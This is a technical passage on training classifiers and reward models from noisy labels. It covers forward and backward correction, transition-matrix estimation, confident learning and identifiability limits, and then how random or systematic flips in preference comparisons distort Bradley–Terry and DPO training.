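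Corrected losses can also be negative. As a network becomes nearly certain of the recorded label "truck", L_A rises and the corrected loss falls, both without limit. A network large enough to memorise its labels can reduce its training loss this way, which may be one reason backward correction often does worse in practice than its guarantee suggests.

### Forward correction

Forward correction leaves the loss alone and changes the prediction. If the network gives "truck" a probability of p, the chance that workers record "truck" should be

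0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p.

Training compares this figure with the recorded label. The loss is lowest when 0.3 + 0.6p equals the actual share of "truck" labels. If workers label a certain kind of picture "truck" 54% of the time, the network learns p = 0.4 and predicts "automobile", whereas a network trained without the correction would predict "truck". After training, the developer discards the matrix and uses p directly.

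For two classes, this moves the cut-off on the noisy probability from 50% to 60%. Natarajan and colleagues show that a simple reweighting has the same effect. In this example, it gives mistakes on images recorded as trucks a weight of 0.4 and those on images recorded as automobiles 0.6.

Forward correction needs no matrix inverse, and with cross-entropy its loss is never negative. Its guarantee is weaker, since it covers only the best possible network and assumes the model is flexible enough to represent it. Forward correction also doesn't restore information lost to the noise. If 40% of trucks are labeled "automobile" and 50% of automobiles are labeled "truck", the expected share of "truck" labels is 50% for an image that is certainly an automobile and 60% for one that is certainly a truck. An error of one percentage point in that share therefore becomes an error of ten points in p, the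 probability that the image is a truck.

Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections on CIFAR images. For CIFAR-10 they moved 60% of the labels in five of the ten classes to a similar class, for example from truck to automobile, and swapped cats with dogs. For CIFAR-100 they moved 60% of every class to the next class in a group of five similar ones. Clean accuracy, from single training runs, was:

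| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no added errors | 90.1% | 68.5% |
| Cross-entropy | 53.6% | 17.1% |
| Backward, known matrix | 74.3% | 36.8% |
| Forward, known matrix | 87.6% | 68.4% |
| Forward, estimated matrix | 77.6% | 15.9% |

Forward correction with the true noise matrix removed practically all the damage from label noise on CIFAR-100, even though most of the labels were wrong, but it didn't help when the matrix was estimated. Correction had less room to improve accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise. Forward correction with the true matrix raised accuracy there from 89.0% to 89.9%, and backward correction lowered it to 84.4%.

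### Reading the matrix off clear cases

The usual way to estimate the matrix from noisy labels relies on anchor points, which are inputs that certainly belong to one class. For a picture that is certainly a truck, the noisy posterior is the truck row of the matrix. Patrini and colleagues first train a network on the noisy labels without correction. For each class, they find the picture with the highest predicted probability of that label and use the network's outputs for that picture as the row. They usually choose the picture at the 97th percentile instead of the one with the highest probability. *Dual T* (2020) describes this estimator as widely used.

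In the two-class example, the probability of a "truck" label would run from 0.3 for the clearest automobile to 0.9 for the clearest truck, which gives the correct flip rates. If even the clearest pictures have only a 90% probability of belonging to their class, the range shrinks to between 0.36 and 0.84, and the estimated flip rates are 16% and 36% instead of 10% and 30%. The network must also estimate the probabilities of the noisy labels accurately. If it has memorised the labels, it will give some of them a probability near 1, and the estimated matrix will show almost no noise.

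The estimator can also fail when most labels in a class are wrong. On CIFAR-100 at 60% noise, the label "dolphin" might be more common on pictures of beavers than on pictures of dolphins. The estimator would then choose a picture of a beaver as its typical dolphin. Patrini and colleagues attribute the poor estimates on CIFAR-100 to the small number of pictures per class, but the estimator would make this mistake even with unlimited data. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) does not need examples whose class is certain, but it still assumes a matrix with a dominant diagonal. The recent *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* also assumes this, in the sense that each label must be more likely for its own class than for any other.

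### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (2019) estimates how often each pair of true and recorded labels occurs, and picks out individual examples that are probably mislabelled. It starts with a network's predictions for pictures the network was not trained on. The threshold for each class is the average probability the network gives that class on pictures recorded as belonging to it. If a picture recorded as "automobile" has a truck probability above the truck threshold, it counts as a truck with a wrong label. Rescaling the counts to match the number of recorded labels in each class gives the estimated frequency of each pair. The developer can then remove the suspect examples and train again. *Confident Learning* reports finding label problems this way in ImageNet, MNIST and a collection of Amazon reviews.

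The method depends on the network predicting a different class from the wrong label. That works for random errors, but not for systematic ones that the network has learned, as on Fashion-MNIST. If workers label 95% of pick-ups "automobile" when the correct label is "truck", the network will predict "automobile" too, and the method is likely to flag the 5% with the correct label.

Flagged examples are therefore an uncertain measure of error. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match those that people recognise. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, which implements the method, to estimate noise rates in several collections of preferences about chat responses. It flagged 39% of the examples in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP,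 but under 4% in HelpSteer, although people labelled all three. The two high figures could also mean that the network could barely predict the preferences in those collections, since even a coin flip would disagree with half of all two-way labels.

### Gold Loss Correction

A developer who has some trusted data doesn't need to guess which pictures are anchor points. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, developed a method they call Gold Loss Correction:

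1. Train a network on the noisy labels.
2. Run it on the trusted trucks and average its output probabilities. The average is the truck row of the matrix. Do the same for every other class.
3. Train a new network with forward correction on the noisy examples and with ordinary cross-entropy on the trusted ones.

Step 2 assumes that, for a given picture, the recorded label does not depend on the true one. This holds if every picture has only one possible true label, or if the labeller sees only the picture.

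If workers label 70% of trucks "automobile", a well-trained network will give "automobile" a probability of about 70% for nearly every truck. Averaging these probabilities gives the right figure, while counting the network's top predictions would suggest that workers label nearly all trucks "automobile".

Hendrycks and colleagues trained at eleven noise strengths from 0 to 100% and reported the area under the error curve, which is roughly the average test error. With 5% of the labels trusted, or 2,500 pictures, the results were:

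| Collection and errors | Trusted data alone | No correction | Forward, matrix from noisy labels | Gold Loss Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 39.6% | 31.9% | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10, one wrong label per class | 39.6% | 53.3% | 38.6% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 82.4% | 48.8% | 47.7% | 42.4% |
| CIFAR-100, one wrong label per class | 82.4% | 62.1% | 61.6% | 27.1% |
| CIFAR-100, similar classes only | 82.4% | 50.9% | 51.0% | 34.8% |

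Trusted labels help most when each class has a single wrong label. If every truck is labelled "automobile" and every other class has its own wrong label, a few trusted examples are enough to work out which class each label stands for. This is why the average error can be 6.6% even though the range includes noise rates near 100%. The estimated matrix was also accurate: in a test on CIFAR-100 with one wrong label per class, replacing it with the true matrix lowered the average error by only about one percentage point.

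Hendrycks and colleagues also tested errors that depend on the picture. They trained a weak network briefly and drew labels at random from its outputs, which gave correct labels for only 40% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. When 5% of the labels were trusted, a new network trained without correction had an error rate of 27.1%, and Gold Loss Correction lowered it to 21.9%. The gain was useful but much smaller than for class-dependent errors. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the weak network's labels had little bias, leaving less to correct. A single matrix of error rates between classes also cannot describe which pictures the weak network found difficult.

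### Two worlds with the same labels

When errors depend on the picture, noisy labels alone may not determine the matrix at all. Suppose workers label a certain kind of blurred picture "automobile" 60% of the time and "truck" 40% of the time. At least two different worlds would produce these labels:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the blurred pictures show | Trucks | Automobiles |
| Share that workers mislabel | 60% | 40% |
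| Recorded "automobile" | 60% | 60% |
| Recorded "truck" | 40% | 40% |
| Right prediction | Truck | Automobile |

If everything else, including the sharp pictures and their labels, is the same in both worlds, any training method receives the same data and gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of the worlds. More pictures would only make the estimate of the 60% more precise.

A developer could assume that the majority is always right, which selects World 2. But the developer cannot confirm this assumption from the labels, and it does not always determine the best prediction. If 42% of the labels on some kind of picture are "truck", perhaps 42% of the pictures show trucks and the workers made no mistakes, or perhaps 60% show trucks and the workers mislabelled 30% of those. Workers are right more often than not in both cases, but the best prediction is "automobile" in the first and "truck"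 in the second.

*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves a limit for two classes that resembles the earlier one by Zhu and colleagues. If flip rates may depend on both the picture and its true class, no method that uses only noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below a constant proportional to the average noise rate, however much data it has. This holds even if anchor points exist and borderline pictures are rare.

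Even when noise depends only on the class, its rates may be impossible to determine from the labels without anchor points. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) reaches the conclusion in its title for noise rates that are the same for every input in a class. In the two-class example, a kind of picture with 54% "truck" labels is probably a truck if there are no errors, but probably an automobile if the flip rates are 0.1 for trucks and 0.3 for automobiles. If no picture is certain to belong to either class, the labels may be consistent with both sets of rates.

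### Assumptions about the errors

One solution is to restrict how the matrix can vary. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, consider groups of pictures that share a matrix. They prove that one noisy label per picture is enough to identify the matrix if the pictures have enough informative features that are independent of one another within each true class. Such features work like additional labels. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with 40% feature-dependent noise, the average error per matrix entry was about 0.08 with features learned from noisy labels and 0.02 to 0.03 with features learned without labels.

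*Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise* (2021) instead assumes, among other things, that the data include every degree of difficulty, from clear cases to close calls, so that correctly labelled neighbours can help correct wrong labels. Under these assumptions, it proves that its method finds a nearly clean classifier, given unlimited data.

Each of these assumptions rules out some worlds in advance. Suppose workers label only 2% of sharp trucks "automobile". A developer who assumes that workers treat sharp and blurred trucks alike would then conclude that World 1 is impossible. But in World 1 that assumption is false, and the developer couldn't tell that from the noisy labels.

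### Several labels for each picture

Having several workers label the same picture adds information. For a group of similar pictures with two possible classes, truck and automobile, there are three unknowns: the share of trucks and the two flip rates. One label per picture gives one number, the share of "truck" labels. Two labels give two numbers, how often both are "truck" and how often both are "automobile". Three labels give three numbers, which is enough to estimate the three unknowns.

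Liu, Cheng and Zhang prove that three labels are both necessary and sufficient for any number of classes, if the matrix is invertible and the labels are conditionally independent. Conditional independence means that, once the picture and its true class are fixed, one worker's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, do not require an invertible matrix, and find that 2c − 1 labels are needed for c classes. That is still three for two classes, but 19 for ten and 1,999 for a thousand.

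Independence is a demanding condition. In all four of these situations, 70% of the labels are "truck":

| Situation | All three labels "truck" | All three labels "automobile" |
|---|---|---|
| All trucks, and each worker errs independently 30% of the time | 34% | 3% |
| 70% trucks, and workers independently mislabel 10% of trucks and 23% of automobiles | 51% | 14% |
| All trucks, and 30% of the pictures mislead every worker | 70% | 30% |
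| 70% trucks, and no errors | 70% | 30% |

Liu, Cheng and Zhang use the first two situations to show that one label is not enough. Three labels can distinguish those two situations, but not the last two. When every worker makes the same mistake, their labels always agree, so a method that assumes independent errors treats those labels as correct. Adding more workers who make the same mistake would not help, because their labels would agree too.

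Even with independent labels, the theorem recovers the matrix only up to a renaming of the classes, and it requires every class to have some chance of being the true one. In both World 1 and World 2, each worker says "automobile" with 60% probability, so we can't tell the worlds apart however many such workers we ask.

Collecting more labels is expensive, so some methods, such as Nguyen and colleagues', generate extra labels from a picture's nearest neighbours. Liu, Cheng and Zhang cite measurements in which over 99% of examples had the same true label as their two nearest neighbours, or about 80% when the features came from training on noisy labels. Neighbours' labels are a reasonable substitute when errors are random, but the nearest neighbours of a blurred truck are probably other blurred trucks, with the same systematic errors. Liu, Cheng and Zhang also warn that labels generated by other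 networks may depend on one another because the networks learn in similar ways.

### What trusted data must cover

With trusted labels for a few of the blurred pictures, it is easy to tell World 1 from World 2. The person who provides these labels must have better information than the workers, such as a sharper copy of each picture, or will make the same mistakes.

The trusted data must also contain enough of the affected pictures. If 1% of pictures are misleading, a random trusted set of 500 contains about five of them. The correction must also treat these pictures separately. In the earlier example, workers mislabelled 2% of sharp trucks and 60% of blurred ones, or 13.6% of all trucks. Gold Loss Correction would estimate this average correctly. But a blurred truck gets the label "truck" only 40% of the time. If workers never mislabel automobiles, forward correction using the average would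 give it a truck probability of 0.40/0.864, or 46%, and the network would still predict "automobile". A separate matrix for blurred pictures would give 0.40/0.40, or 100%.

### Results on feature-dependent errors

Clothing1M provides a realistic test, with a million pictures from online shops labeled in 14 categories. Another 50,000 pictures have checked labels, and some pictures have both kinds. Patrini and colleagues used this overlap to estimate the matrix. Forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training on the 50,000 checked pictures alone gave 75.2%, and continuing to train the corrected network on them gave 80.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues reached 80.7% with Gold Loss Correction, against 79.0% for forward correction under the same procedure. In both studies, the checked labels seem to have helped more than the correction. The modest gain from the matrix is unsurprising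 if the errors depend on the picture, and Im and Grigas cite a statistical test that rejects purely class-dependent noise in real-world collections.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports the same difficulty. Methods based on a transition matrix did much worse under feature-dependent noise than under uniform noise. Even under uniform noise, their estimates of the matrix became much less accurate when more than half of the labels were wrong, and classification accuracy fell as well. For comparison, ordinary training on pictures of blood cells scored about 95% with 20% feature-dependent noise, 75% with 50%, and at most 17% with 90%. This pattern agrees with Oyen and colleagues' earlier conclusion that different methods tend to fail at similar amounts and shapes of noise.

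Some researchers are more optimistic about using a single matrix. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, from September 2026, still assumes class-dependent noise and notes that this assumption has worked in practice even where the errors may vary between inputs. This is plausible when the errors vary only slightly, as they seem to for many of the human labels on CIFAR images. Pan and colleagues consider the assumption unsuitable for human preferences, where complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. Their method for reward models instead leaves out examples whose recorded preference conflicts with those of similar examples. This can remove isolated mistakes, but it can't detect a mistake that raters make on all similar examples, because the recorded preferences then agree.

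## From class labels to comparisons between two responses

A comparison between two responses has only one possible wrong label, so errors can't be spread across several. The tipping point is therefore 50%, above which wrong labels outnumber correct ones, even if raters err completely at random. Networks have learned from data with 80% or 90% wrong labels, but those errors were spread across nine or more wrong classes, so the results overstate how much noise a reward model can tolerate.

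In MNIST experiments, Rolnick and colleagues used 20 random labels for every clean one. With ten classes, the correct label makes up 14.3% of the labels on average, and each wrong one 9.5%. With only two possible labels, ten of the 20 random labels would be correct on average, so the correct label would make up 11 of every 21, or 52.4%, and the wrong one 47.6%. The lead is 4.8 percentage points in both cases, but it is harder to detect with two labels, because chance moves their counts more when both are so common. The lead over any one wrong label reaches two standard deviations at about 420 labels with ten classes and about 1,760 with two.

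In comparisons, the two "classes" are just positions, so class-dependent noise means that the error rate depends on which position holds the better response. Suppose raters favour the response on the left, and err 10% of the time when the better response is on the left and 30% when it is on the right. If the developer randomly shuffles the two responses, the flip rate is 20% for every pair, whatever the responses contain, so the systematic error becomes random. Shuffling doesn't remove a preference for long responses, because a response's length doesn't depend on its position.

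### How random flips distort the scores

Under the Bradley–Terry model, even a careful rater sometimes picks the worse response, since the chance of preferring the first one is σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the score difference. Now suppose that a flip reverses the recorded choice with probability e. The record favours the first response if the rater preferred it and no flip occurred, or if the rater preferred the other one and a flip did occur:

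P = (1 − e)σ(d) + e(1 − σ(d)) = e + (1 − 2e)σ(d).

If e is below one half, P is on the same side of one half as σ(d), as with any two classes that have equal flip rates. The better response therefore still wins most of the recorded comparisons, and the order within the pair doesn't change.

The size of the gap does not survive. A reward model trained on these records without correction fits the gap that would produce P under the Bradley–Terry model, which is logit(P) = log(P/(1 − P)). However large the true gap, P cannot exceed 1 − e, so the fitted gap cannot exceed logit(1 − e):

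| True gap | Fitted gap, 5% flips | Fitted gap, 20% flips | Fitted gap, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 1.32 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 2.94 | 1.38 | 0.41 |
| Unlimited | 2.94 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Small score gaps shrink by a factor of about 1 − 2e, and large ones shrink much more, so the records no longer follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose A's score is 2 above B's and B's is 2 above C's. Under the model, the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two gaps. But if 20% of the labels are flipped, fitting each pair separately would give gaps of 0.99 for A and B, 0.99 for B and C, and 1.32 for A and C. No set of scores can match all three, so training produces scores that are a compromise between them.

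*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues that a reward model used only to pick the best of several responses doesn't need accurate probabilities, as long as its scores put the responses in the right order. Random flips usually leave this order intact. When raters compare every pair of responses equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their total number of wins, and even with the flips, a better response is more likely than a worse one to beat any given opponent.

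With less regular data, the distortion can change the order of responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose X is 8 points better than Z, and raters compare X only with Z. Y is 4 points better than Z, but raters compare the two only through a chain of intermediate responses, each one point apart. If 20% of labels are flipped and each response gets its own score, the fit places X 1.38 points above Z and Y 4 × 0.57 = 2.28 points above Z. It therefore ranks Y above X, although X is 4 points better. Such chains are probably rare in practice, but more labels of the same kind would not correct the ranking.

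### Building a constant error rate into training

The remedy is to fit the formula that includes e, which is forward correction for two labels. Christiano and colleagues did this with e = 5%, so their model predicts P = 0.05 + 0.9σ(d). They reasoned that people have a constant chance of making a mistake, even when one option is far better. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, that chance approaches zero as the gap grows. At a gap of 8, a rater would pick the worse clip only about once in 3,000 comparisons.

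A few careless answers can therefore do a lot of damage to the plain model. At a fitted gap of 4, a label for the worse response pulls the gap down with a strength of 0.98, while a label for the better one pushes it up with a strength of 0.02, so one flipped label cancels about 55 correct ones. With the 5% error rate built into the model, the downward pull at the same gap falls to 0.24. At a gap of 8 it is only 0.006, so a flip in a very clear case has almost no influence.

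Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, tested the same formula in simulations, among other methods. Their paper is about training a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but their simulations use a linear score, in which the true gap is a weighted sum of 10 or 50 features. They generated 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons with one label each and flipped 10% to 40% of the labels at random. They measured error as the distance between the fitted and true weights, relative to the size of the true weights. The average error was 0.63 for the plain model, 0.39 with a constant flip rate built in, and 0.16 for a fit to the correct labels.

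Nearly all of this improvement was in the scale of the weights. Their direction, or the proportions between them, determines how the model ranks responses. The angle between the fitted and true directions was 22° for the plain model and 21° with the correction, compared with 9° for correct labels. When no labels were flipped, the correction raised the relative error from 0.16 to 0.31, even though Luo and colleagues had chosen the assumed flip rate on clean validation data.

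### The cost in comparisons

Flips also make it harder to tell which response is better. The better response's expected lead in the recorded choices is

2P − 1 = (1 − 2e)(2σ(d) − 1),

so flips shrink the lead by the factor 1 − 2e. For a close comparison, the number of labels needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of that lead, so random flips multiply the requirement by 1/(1 − 2e)²:

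| Flip rate | Labels needed for a close comparison, relative to no flips |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 47.6% (20 random labels per clean one) | 441 times |

If a careful rater prefers the better response 55% of the time, that response's lead in votes reaches two standard deviations after about 400 labels. If 25% of the labels are flipped, this takes 1,600 labels, and if 47.6% are flipped, it takes about 176,000. The bound by Zhu and colleagues gives the same factor of increase, because their signal strength is 1 − 2e when there are two possible labels, where e is the fraction flipped.

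For clear cases the multiplier can be larger, but few labels are needed. If every careful rater would agree, one label is enough when no labels are flipped. When 25% of labels are flipped, the majority of eleven labels is still wrong 3% of the time.

Training data for reward models rarely includes several labels for the same pair. Sun and colleagues contrast this with public leaderboards, where people vote between two chatbots' answers. One such leaderboard had over 1.7 million votes on 130 chatbots, or more than 26,000 contests for each. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A reward model must therefore pool comparisons whose responses have similar features, as an image classifier pools similar pictures.

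The choice of training pairs also matters. Sun and colleagues used an existing reward model in place of human raters to score ten responses to each prompt. When they trained new reward models only on pairs of middle-ranked responses, the models often failed to pick out better responses. Training on pairs of the best and worst responses worked much better. Two randomly chosen responses to the same prompt differed about as little as two middle-ranked ones, so ordinary preference data may consist largely of close calls, where flipped labels do a lot of harm.

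### An example with quality and length

More labels help only if the errors are random. Suppose each response has a quality and a length, and a reward model scores it as

a × quality + b × length.

In every pair, one response is better by one unit of quality. The better response is one unit longer in half of the pairs and one unit shorter in the other half. The true preference depends only on quality, so the right value of b is zero.

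The score gap in favour of the better response is a + b in the first half and a − b in the second. With enough data, training matches these gaps to the logits of the recorded choice rates. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, the better response wins 70% of comparisons in both halves. Then a + b and a − b both equal logit(0.7) = 0.85, so a = 0.85 and b = 0.

Now suppose raters favor longer responses, so that they are right 99% of the time when the better response is longer but only 40% of the time when it is shorter. Then a + b = logit(0.99) = 4.60 and a − b = logit(0.40) = −0.41, so a = 2.10 and b = 2.50.

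| | Random flips | Raters drawn to length |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 30% | 30.5% |
| Weight on quality | 0.85 | 2.10 |
| Weight on length | 0 | 2.50 |
| Agreement with held-out raters | 70% | 79.5% |
| Picks the better response | 100% | 50% |

The two training sets have almost the same noise rate. The model trained on random flips always picks the better response, but agrees with new raters only 70% of the time because 30% of their labels are wrong. The model trained on labels from raters who favor length always picks the longer response. It agrees with those raters on 99% of the first half and 60% of the second, an average of 79.5%, but picks the better response only half the time. A developer who checks reward models against more labels from the same raters would choose the worse model, as with the Fashion-MNIST networks.

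Checking how well the Bradley–Terry model fits would not help either. Random flips violate the model, as the shrunken gaps showed, but the choices of raters who favor length fit it perfectly, because these raters behave like careful raters whose scores include length. If two responses are equally good, the model gives the one that is one unit longer a 92% chance of being preferred.

The errors do harm even if most labels are right in both halves. If the raters are right 60% of the time when the better response is shorter, the weights become 2.50 on quality and 2.10 on length. The model then scores the better response higher in every training pair. But in a new pair where the worse response is longer by two units, the worse response scores higher by 4.20 − 2.50 = 1.70. With class labels, an ideal learner predicts correctly wherever the correct label is the most frequent. But a reward model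 uses one set of scores for all pairs, so a bias too weak to change the result of one comparison can change the result of another.

This can even happen among the pairs that raters compared. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and careful raters would always agree. Suppose also that flips reverse 49% of the comparisons between A and B, 49% of those between A and C, and none between B and C. The majority is still right for each pair. But if raters compare each pair equally often, B wins 74.5% of its comparisons and A only 51%, so the fitted model ranks B above A.

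### Flip rates that vary from pair to pair

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) let e differ between comparisons. Their method estimates each comparison's flip rate while training the language model, and uses the estimate in the formula above. A label with an estimated flip rate of 50% has no influence on training, and a label with a higher rate counts as a preference for the other response. The estimate depends on how long the responses are, how improbable the language model finds them, and how far apart it scores them.

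Xu and colleagues deliberately chose features that don't depend on the order of the two responses. For length, these are the average of the two lengths and the absolute difference between them. The method can therefore learn that raters make more mistakes when responses are long, but not that they favour the longer response. In the example, both halves have the same absolute difference in length. Since the biased labels already fit the Bradley–Terry model without any flips, nothing would lead the method to infer any.

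Whether a pattern in the flips changes the direction of the weights depends on the pattern and on the features. Luo and colleagues begin with flips that are independent of the features. If the features are also spread symmetrically in all directions, such flips shrink the fitted weights but leave their direction intact. They then made flips more likely when a comparison had a high value on a nuisance feature, one that is unrelated to the true preference. With Gaussian (bell-curve) features, the direction was again safe. With skewed features it was not, and the angle errors were:

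| Flip rate | Plain Bradley–Terry fit | Method of Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16° | 14° |
| 20% | 24° | 22° |
| 30% | 37° | 36° |
| 40% | 58° | 59° |

A fit to the correct labels had an error of 9°. Averaged over the four flip rates, the plain fit had an error of 34°, compared with 22° under random flips, where the error comes only from limited data.

In the Gaussian case, the label errors cancel and the nuisance feature gains no weight. Among comparisons with a high value on that feature, the first response is better about as often as the second, so flips favour each response about equally often. Skewed features upset this balance. If the first response is better in most of these comparisons, most flips favour the second, and the fitted model puts weight on the nuisance feature to account for the difference.

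Real comparisons have some protection against this. If the order of the two responses is random, the differences between their features cannot be skewed, because swapping the responses reverses every sign. The effect of a flip rate that depends only on how much the lengths differ should therefore mostly cancel, provided length is unrelated to quality. This symmetry doesn't help with the raters who favour longer responses. Their errors depend on whether the longer response is the worse one, so their flips all favour length.

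Luo and colleagues describe an extreme version of this, in which the flipped comparisons are exactly those where a wrong direction, such as one that mixes quality with length, disagrees with the true direction. When the preferences are clear enough that careful raters hardly ever err, the recorded labels then follow the wrong direction perfectly. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, flipping 10% of the comparisons is enough to turn the direction by 18°, and flipping 30% turns it by 54°. Their method starts from a plain fit and looks for labels that contradict it. Starting from the wrong direction, it would find hardly any such labels, and Luo and colleagues expect it to stay near that direction.

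### What a single label reveals about a flip

When a recorded label favours the worse response, either the label was flipped or a careful rater chose wrongly between two responses of similar quality. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that trains agents on the preferences of simulated raters, models these two errors separately. One setting controls how often raters choose the worse option when the rewards are similar, and another sets a fixed probability of flipping each choice. The simulated raters can also make a systematic error by giving more weight to the end of a clip.

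Luo and colleagues calculated how well anyone could tell a flip from an ordinary choice using a single label. Even if the true gap d is known, and a label is as likely to be flipped as not, the best possible guess is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 2% at a gap of 4. To identify every flip among n comparisons, every gap must be slightly larger than log n, or about 10 for 20,000 comparisons. At that gap, a careful rater would choose the worse response about once in 20,000 comparisons.

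Flips are usually less common than that. With a flip rate of 10%, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

| True gap | Careful rater picks the worse response | A label for the worse response is due to a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 15% |
| 1 | 27% | 23% |
| 2 | 12% | 45% |
| 4 | 2% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 99.7% |

When a label favors the lower-scoring response, a flip becomes a likelier explanation than an honest choice once the gap between the two scores exceeds 2.2. This threshold is logit(0.9), which is also the largest gap that a plain model can fit at a 10% flip rate. Below it, a developer who reversed every suspicious label would reverse more honest choices than flips.

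Flips on close calls are therefore almost impossible to find, but they also do less harm because the two responses are similar in quality. According to Luo and colleagues, these flips mainly affect the scale of the scores. Clear cases determine the direction of the weights, but the size of the gaps between scores can be estimated only from close calls, where a careful rater's choices vary with the gap. Extra flips there make raters look less certain than they are, and no method can fully correct this with one label per comparison.

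Flips do more damage in clear cases, but they are also easier to find there. Luo and colleagues simulated careless clicks by flipping 5% or 10% of all labels, choosing only comparisons whose gap exceeded a threshold. Their method gives each label a weight, which stays at full strength if the label matches the fitted model's prediction and is reduced or reversed if the label strongly contradicts it. With a threshold of 1.5, the method flagged 70% of the flips, and 83% of the labels it flagged were flips. At 4.5, the figures were 98% and 94%.

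However, finding individual flips improved the direction of the weights little more than assuming a constant flip rate did. At a threshold of 3.5, the angle error was 8.6° for the plain fit and 5.3° for both the new method and the constant flip rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed. A fit to the correct labels was off by 4.5°. When mistakes are rare and unrelated to anything else in the responses, the older correction seems to be nearly as good as the new method.

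Sun and colleagues simulated only raters who err more often when two responses have similar scores, with overall error rates from 5% to 38%. They compared Bradley–Terry reward models with ordinary classifiers that look at one response at a time and predict whether it won its comparison. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but their performance fell more as errors increased. The raters followed the Bradley–Terry assumption exactly, with all the score gaps multiplied by a constant, so a failure of that assumption can't explain the difference. It probably comes from learning with limited data.

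A developer could also ask raters which comparisons are clear. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose showing raters two preferences and asking which is stronger. They argue that people make such comparisons more consistently than they assign numerical ratings. The answers would help separate careless mistakes from close calls, but they would not help find a bias that raters share. Raters who overvalue length would probably also say that a long response is clearly better than a short one, and training on their answers would then widen the gap between the two responses' rewards.

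## Reward models trained on flawed comparisons

Many recent experiments with flawed comparisons skip the separate reward model and train a language model on the comparisons directly. The usual method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It keeps a fixed copy of the language model, called the reference model, and scores a response y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

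where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the response, and β is a constant. A response scores highly if training has made it more likely. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry model and fits them to the recorded choices, as a developer would fit a reward model. Flipped labels should therefore distort both kinds of score in much the same way.

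### Random flips

Luo and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of chat responses rated by another language model. They flipped up to 30% of the labels at random before training, then had the trained models answer 2,000 prompts. A separate reward model compared the answers with those of a model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO) on the original labels. A model of equal quality would win 50% of these contests. Models trained by DPO won 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

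According to Xu and colleagues, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports a steeper loss, in which a 10% increase in flips could reduce the win rate by 30%. The two results are hard to compare because win rates depend on the opponent and the judge.

Reward models also lose accuracy gradually. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained them on HelpSteer2, a set of 8,677 comparisons that people graded on seven steps from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", with a tie in the middle. They replaced some of the grades with random draws from the seven steps. Three of the steps favour the worse response, so a random draw reverses a preference only 43% of the time. The last two columns show how often the trained model gave the better of two responses the higher score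 on two standard tests:

| Grades replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The four-point drop on RewardBench in the second row may be partly due to chance. In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved grades one step up or down with equal probability, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverse a preference. Accuracy varied between 80.8% and 84.6%, with no clear relation to how many grades they moved. The upward and downward moves cancel on average, so although they call this noise systematic, the result doesn't show that reward models withstand a bias that raters share.

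The random grades reduced accuracy most on difficult comparisons. With 75% of grades replaced, accuracy fell from 94% to 87% on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions and from 73% to 55% on its hard chat questions, where it was close to guessing.

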